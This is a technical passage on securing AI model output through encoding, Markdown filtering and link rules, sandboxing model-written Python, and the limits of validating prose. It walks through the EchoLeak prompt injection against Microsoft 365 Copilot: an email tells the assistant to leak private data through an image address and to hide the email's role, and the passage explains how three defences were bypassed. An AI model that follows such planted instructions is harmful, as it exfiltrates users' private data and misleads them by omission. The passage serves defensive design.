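If the text should appear exactly as written, output encoding solves this problem. The application replaces each character that has a special meaning with a code that displays as that character. A report title changes like this:

```
model's text:     Q&A <draft>
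in the page:      Q&amp;A &lt;draft&gt;
on the screen:    Q&A <draft>
```

Encoding keeps text from being read as part of a document's syntax, as a placeholder does in an SQL query. It must suit where the text will go, because HTML, web addresses and JavaScript treat different characters as special. The application should encode the text only once, when it builds the page, because an ampersand encoded twice appears to the reader as `&amp;`. For a string inside a JSON document, an ordinary JSON library adds the necessary escapes.

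Encoding everything is too strict if the model is supposed to write headings, lists and links. Many assistants write these in Markdown, a notation that an application converts to HTML. The application can parse the answer, keep only permitted elements and build the page from what remains. It also needs a rule for links and images, because they can leak data without any script. A web address can include text from a private document, and the browser sends that text to the server in the address when the user clicks a link, or automatically when the address is for an image.

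Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents, had a vulnerability that could leak private data through its answers. Researchers at the security company Aim reported it to Microsoft in early 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer then included an image whose address contained private data, and the employee's browser requested the image.

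Microsoft had three defences against this, and each failed for a different reason:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection, but the instructions read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it didn't recognise every way of writing them in Markdown.
- A content security policy, which tells a browser where a page may load things from, allowed only listed sites. One of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

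The filter failed because the program that displayed the answer recognised more forms of link than the filter did, a mismatch known as a parser differential. The policy's failure resembles the Cowork leak, where a permitted address offered more functions than the developers had considered. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

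Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend a safe subset of Markdown, a list of approved sites and a strict content security policy, among other measures, in *EchoLeak*. They expect the policy to block automatically loaded images that an output filter might miss, but they inferred this from published accounts and didn't test it. A policy on images doesn't stop a person from following a link, so the application also needs a rule for links.

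The simplest rule is not to render links, which is how *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business. A less drastic option is to number the documents the user may open and let the model cite, for example, `document 3`. The application then writes the address itself, so the model's text never becomes part of a link.

A sandbox around the model wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak, because the data left through the employee's browser. The browser's policy acts as the sandbox in this case, but even a perfect policy wouldn't have stopped the browser from displaying a false or misleading answer.

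### Prose for people and other models

Suppose the hotel's agent sends a guest this message: "Your refund of €40 will arrive on Friday." An application can check that the message is short, contains no HTML and goes to the right guest. It can't determine from the text whether the refund exists, because that information is in the hotel's accounts. This limit doesn't come from Rice's theorem, which is about the behaviour of programs, not sentences.

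Whether a message improperly discloses information depends on who receives it. "Ms Ito left early for a hospital appointment" may be useful to the manager on duty but a serious breach of privacy if sent to another guest. Any grammar check gives the same result in both cases because the words are the same. Scanners can catch a password or a card number with a recognisable form, but a model can reveal a private fact in ordinary words.

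An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee couldn't see that an outsider had influenced the answer.

Text passed to another language model can't be reliably encoded so that the model treats it as data, whereas HTML encoding reliably makes a browser display a tag instead of acting on it. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around text from outside and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them. This may help, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. A schema with a `message` field doesn't protect against commands in the message, and even CapLite doesn't check the body of an email.

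Developers can still avoid relying on the model for the riskiest facts. The hotel's application could insert a refund's amount and date from its accounts and let the model write only the greeting. The application can also restrict what the model reads. An agent that never receives other guests' records can't reveal them, however persuasive an attacker is. Once an agent has both private information and permission to write freely to an outsider, the hotel needs a person or another model to judge what it writes, and either can be wrong.

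The following table compares the kinds of text:

| Kind of text | What validation establishes | What a sandbox adds | What both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in a general language, such as Python | the syntax is valid and certain obvious commands are absent | limits on files, network access, time and memory | wrong results; damage to anything the program may change |
| Program in a restricted language, such as CEL | the program can act only through the functions supplied | limits on time and memory; protection if the interpreter has a flaw | wrong results; misuse of the supplied functions |
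| Text that another program parses later, such as HTML | encoded text stays data; links lead only to approved sites | a browser policy limits what the page can load | false content; approved sites that pass data on |
| Prose | length, recipient, and any facts the application inserted | limits on what the model can read and therefore reveal | truth, omissions, and disclosure of what the model did read |

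### A data-analysis agent in two designs

An online shop wants its regional managers to be able to ask questions about orders. In one design, a developer writes ten SQL queries, and the model picks one of them and a year between 2016 and 2025:

```
{"report": "revenue_by_month", "year": 2025}
```

The application takes the manager's region from the login. Each region has only 100 possible calls, so the developer can run them all before release and look at the results. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a person only has to understand ten particular programs.

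In the other design, the model writes Python. Suppose a manager asks, "Did the customers who complained in May come back?" None of the ten queries combines complaints with later orders, so the first agent has to admit that it can't answer. The second agent might write:

```
complained = complaints[complaints.month == "2025-05"].customer
later = orders[orders.month > "2025-05"].customer
print(complained.isin(later).mean())
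```

The application can't tell in advance what such programs will do, so it runs them in a sandbox. The sandbox contains a copy of the region's complaints and orders, has no network access and holds no passwords. The application stops any program after 30 seconds, then deletes the sandbox. It encodes the printed result before showing it to the manager.

Most of the risks now depend on isolation instead of validation:

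| Risk | Ten fixed queries | Model-written Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting orders | none of the queries writes anything | the program has only a copy |
| Reading another region's orders | every query filters by the manager's region | the copy holds one region |
| Sending data to an outsider | none of the queries contacts another server | the sandbox has no network |
| Running for hours | the developer has timed every query | the application stops the program |
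| Giving a wrong answer | the developer has reviewed every query, but the model may pick the wrong one | nobody has reviewed the calculation |

Isolation doesn't prevent wrong answers, and the Python above gives one because it counts complaints instead of customers. If one customer complained three times and came back, while another complained once and didn't, the program prints 0.75, although only half of the customers returned. The sandbox doesn't block the code, because it is valid, reads only permitted data and finishes at once. An automated test or a careful colleague might catch the mistake.

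With fixed queries, the agent can't answer questions nobody anticipated, and answering those may be the main reason for having an agent. Datadog Security Labs explain in their account of the Postgres flaw that a developer of an ordinary application would let users control only some parts of an SQL statement, but agents often need more open-ended tools. The shop can partly make up for this by recording the questions its agent couldn't answer and adding queries for the common ones. It could also use the fixed queries for routine reports and keep the Python sandbox for everything else.

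### When a constraint can replace a sandbox

Free-form text doesn't always need a sandbox. Suppose the shop's first agent also writes a title for each chart. The title can be any string, but the application encodes it before displaying it, so no interpreter treats it as instructions. The title may still be misleading, which a sandbox wouldn't prevent.

A constraint can take the place of a sandbox for the agent's output if all of these conditions hold:

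- The developer wrote every program that runs, or the model writes in a language that can act only through functions the developer has reviewed.
- The application checks the model's values and passes them to those programs as data.
- The interpreter really is limited to the restricted language, unlike LangChain's calculator, which passed its expressions on to Python.
- The receiving system enforces the user's permissions, so that a valid request can't reach somebody else's data.
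- Limits on time, memory and the number of calls prevent a valid request from tying up the system.

The shop's ten queries can meet all five. Even then, a read-only database account takes little effort to set up and protects against a mistake in one of the queries.

If the model writes a program in a general-purpose language, a constraint can't replace the sandbox, however strict the schema around the program is. A checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless, but for a coding agent it would refuse too much ordinary work. The sandbox is necessary even if only one field holds code. For example, if the shop adds an eleventh report called `custom`, with a field for Python code, the agent needs a sandbox even if managers rarely choose that report.
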